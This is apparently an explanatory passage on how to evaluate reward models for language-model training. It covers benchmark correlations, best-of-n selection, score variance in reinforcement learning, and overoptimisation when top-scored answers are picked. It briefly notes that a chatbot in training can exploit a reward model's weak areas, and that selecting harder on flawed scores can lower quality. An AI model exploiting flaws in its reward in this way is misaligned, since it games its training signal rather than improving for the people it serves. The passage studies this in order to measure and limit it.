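Pairwise accuracy on the human choices best predicted the users' verdict, and the benchmark's overall correlation with that verdict was 0.77. Accuracy on checkable answers predicted it less well, and the Spearman and Kendall correlations barely predicted it. Results on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it, at least among these strong reward models.

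That last result is weak evidence about correlations between scores and ratings of single answers, because Frick and colleagues' correlations compare rankings of whole chatbots. The larger Athene model's ranking of the 20 chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the users' ranking, but the model agreed with only 67% of the users' individual choices. Knowing which chatbot is better doesn't help when all the candidate answers come from the same one, as they did in this training.

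The team got a slightly higher correlation, 0.80, when they judged each reward model on its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures, so the best one will tend to look better than it is. Most of the training prompts came from the same pool of votes as the test pairs, which favours the human-choice measures. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena prompts will probably be less predictive for a developer whose prompts differ from them.

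### Benchmarks that resemble selection

Best-of-n selection picks a worse answer if even one outscores the best. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore gave a reward model credit for a prompt only if it scored the winning answer above every losing answer in a list. If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will score the winner above both answers in a list with two losers 64% of the time.

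Scorers with equal pairwise accuracy can differ widely on this test. On harmful prompts, ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both right on about 66% of pairs, but ArmoRM passed 49.7% of the lists and Gemini passed 29.9%. When Zhou and colleagues used reward models for best-of-n selection on four outside benchmarks, the list results predicted success better than the pairwise results. The labels came from GPT-4's ratings, which matched human choices on 75% of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78% of harmlessness pairs.

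Malik and colleagues ran a much larger check with RewardBench 2. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, so neither reward models nor chatbots should have trained on them. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version. Some of that drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two, but the new material is also hard. The best model overall was right on only 66% of prompts with precise instructions, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

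The team then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests. The models' RewardBench 2 results had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they chose. This is strong evidence that more accurate reward models choose better answers, but the conditions were favourable. The reward models varied widely in quality, which raises a correlation. Among the 17 for which the team published both figures, the correlation is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 if we exclude three that the team deliberately trained on reversed labels. The answers came from a fairly weak chatbot, because stronger ones got too many right for the choice to matter. Nearly all the tests also have checkable answers. Liu and colleagues found a similar link for RM-Bench, again in mathematics and code.

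A reward model can get better at selecting answers without becoming more accurate on a benchmark. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained to give paraphrases similar scores was less accurate than the standard one on the original RewardBench pairs. Yet it picked better answers out of 64, according to a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, and a chatbot fine-tuned on its choices was better too. The paraphrase training probably removed some errors caused by unusual wording.

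### Why training is harder to predict

Malik and colleagues also used the 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, always starting from the same chatbot, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the chatbot's own model line, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
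| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on a different Llama chatbot | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Very poor reward models produced poor chatbots, but above a RewardBench 2 score of about 50, greater accuracy brought no further improvement. The three reward models that were best at selection raised the chatbot's average by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while less accurate ones from the chatbot's own model line raised it by 5 to 7. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own chatbot instead of downloading the finished reward model.

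They also found that reward models are biased towards answers from the language model they were built on. They compared how reward models from three families ranked eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts. Each family ranked its own base model's answers slightly higher than the other families did, whichever preference data the models had trained on. If the bias adds the same amount to the score of every answer from one chatbot, it doesn't affect best-of-n selection among that chatbot's answers, but it does distort comparisons between chatbots. The experiment doesn't show whether the bias is related to the training results.

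*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason accuracy can fail to predict training results. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Their accuracy is identical, and best-of-n selection would choose the same answer with either. In reinforcement learning, though, how much training raises or lowers the chatbot's probability of giving each answer depends on how far that answer's score is from the average. The best answer scores 1 above average with the first model but only 0.1 above with the second, so the chatbot learns more slowly from the second.

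Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

1 / (variance of the scores)^(1/3)

where the variance is taken over the chatbot's own answers to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long, even if the reward model ranks every answer perfectly.

In their main experiment, the team treated ArmoRM's scores as the true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the chatbot's own answers and other chatbots' answers, and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten would otherwise change the variance. The table shows three of the five trained models, the compressed version and the true scores.

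| Source of the scores | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own answers only | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other answers only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The chatbot improved much more slowly when trained on the squeezed scores, which were perfectly accurate, than when trained with less accurate reward models. Across all six reward models, the true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. The second correlation was negative mainly because the squeezed scores had such low variance. Among the five trained reward models, those with higher variance also tended to be more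 accurate on the chatbot's own answers, so most of the evidence that variance matters separately from accuracy comes from the squeezed scores.

At first, the chatbot improved faster when trained with an imperfect reward model than with the true scores. But if training continued for long enough, improvement with the imperfect model levelled off sooner, and quality sometimes fell. All five trained reward models gave scores with a higher variance than the true scores, so some of their spread must have been error or exaggeration. In a separate test of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own scores but not in the true scores, because the model was inaccurate. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true improvement better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

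A reward model can meet this requirement and still give similar scores to equally good answers, as Jiang and colleagues demand, by giving clearly different scores only to answers that people rate differently.

The training algorithm matters too. The main experiment used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so shrinking the gaps between all the scores for a prompt by the same factor would make no difference.

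The reward model trained only on other chatbots' answers was 76% accurate on such answers but only 59% accurate on answers from the chatbot being trained, and training with it worked poorly. On a public benchmark, it would have looked like one of the best. Developers therefore need to measure a reward model's accuracy on their own chatbot's answers, and to measure it again as training changes those answers.

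### Errors among the highest scores

A fault in the top 1% of scores has almost no effect on a correlation over all answers. But best-of-n selection picks from that top 1% about 4% of the time when n is 4, 47% when n is 64, and 92% when n is 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a formula. Put the answers to a prompt in order of score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at position u. Then

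expected quality of the chosen answer = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, from 0 to 1

As n grows, nearly all the weight moves towards u = 1. A larger n can therefore make the choice worse only if Q falls somewhere as u increases. If Q falls only near u = 1, the fall matters only once n is large enough to put much weight there.

Whether Q falls depends on the kind of errors in the scores. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to quality, the highest-scored answers keep getting better, which is why the formula at the start of this section has no peak. If huge overestimates are more common than a bell curve allows, a very high score eventually indicates only a huge error, and picking the highest-scored answer becomes no better than picking at random. It can become worse than random if the errors are largest for bad answers.

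Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in the checkable part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 13 reward models and five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the average correctness of the four top-scored answers out of 32 with that of all 32. The top four were worse in only six cases, all of them in writing code. With Eurus-7B, the best n was 2, and the share of correct programs was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, picking an answer at random was better than selecting by score at any n, and selecting from 32 answers lowered the share of correct programs by 7.6 to 17.1 points. So at these values of n, overoptimisation is rare but can be severe.

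The team then used half of each task's prompts to set a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six bad cases, the limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points over always choosing from 32 answers. The quality of the top four predicted very well where a limit would help, but ordinary accuracy at ranking answers to the same prompt did about equally well. Unlike ranking accuracy, the top-score check also indicates how large n can safely be.

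All these tasks have checkable answers. An equivalent test for open-ended prompts would require people to rate the top-scored answers. Fein and colleagues came closest when they had readers compare the highest-scored and lowest-scored of 64 stories. Readers narrowly preferred the highest-scored story, but this doesn't show whether it was any better than the highest-scored of eight.

### Choosing a yardstick

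A reward model's accuracy at comparing answers to the same prompt predicts fairly well how good it will be at selecting answers. For training, this accuracy helps rule out bad reward models but is much less useful for predicting which of several decent ones will produce the best chatbot. The right test therefore depends on whether the reward model will be used for selection or training.

| Use of the scores | What to measure | Which answers to test |
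|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Within-prompt correlation with ratings, and the average rating of the top-scored answers | Many answers per prompt from the chatbot in use |
| Reinforcement learning | Within-prompt accuracy together with the spread of scores, then a short training run | The chatbot's current answers |
| Choosing pairs for DPO | Pairwise accuracy, especially in the weakest categories | Pairs from the chatbot to be trained |
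| Filtering answers to many prompts | Average rating of the answers kept | A sample of the whole collection |
| Comparing chatbots | Agreement between average scores and average ratings | Answers from chatbots of several model families |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a reward model can be more accurate at comparing answers to the same prompt and still select worse answers across prompts, so filtering needs to be tested separately.

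For best-of-n selection, a developer can also measure the gain directly. The developer could sample 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and have several people rate the top-scored answer and a randomly chosen one without knowing which is which. If the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, the average gain will have a standard error of 0.07 points, which is small enough to detect the gain of 0.27 that a within-prompt correlation of 0.3 would give in the opening example. Repeating the test with the best of 64 answers would show whether the extra sampling still helps.
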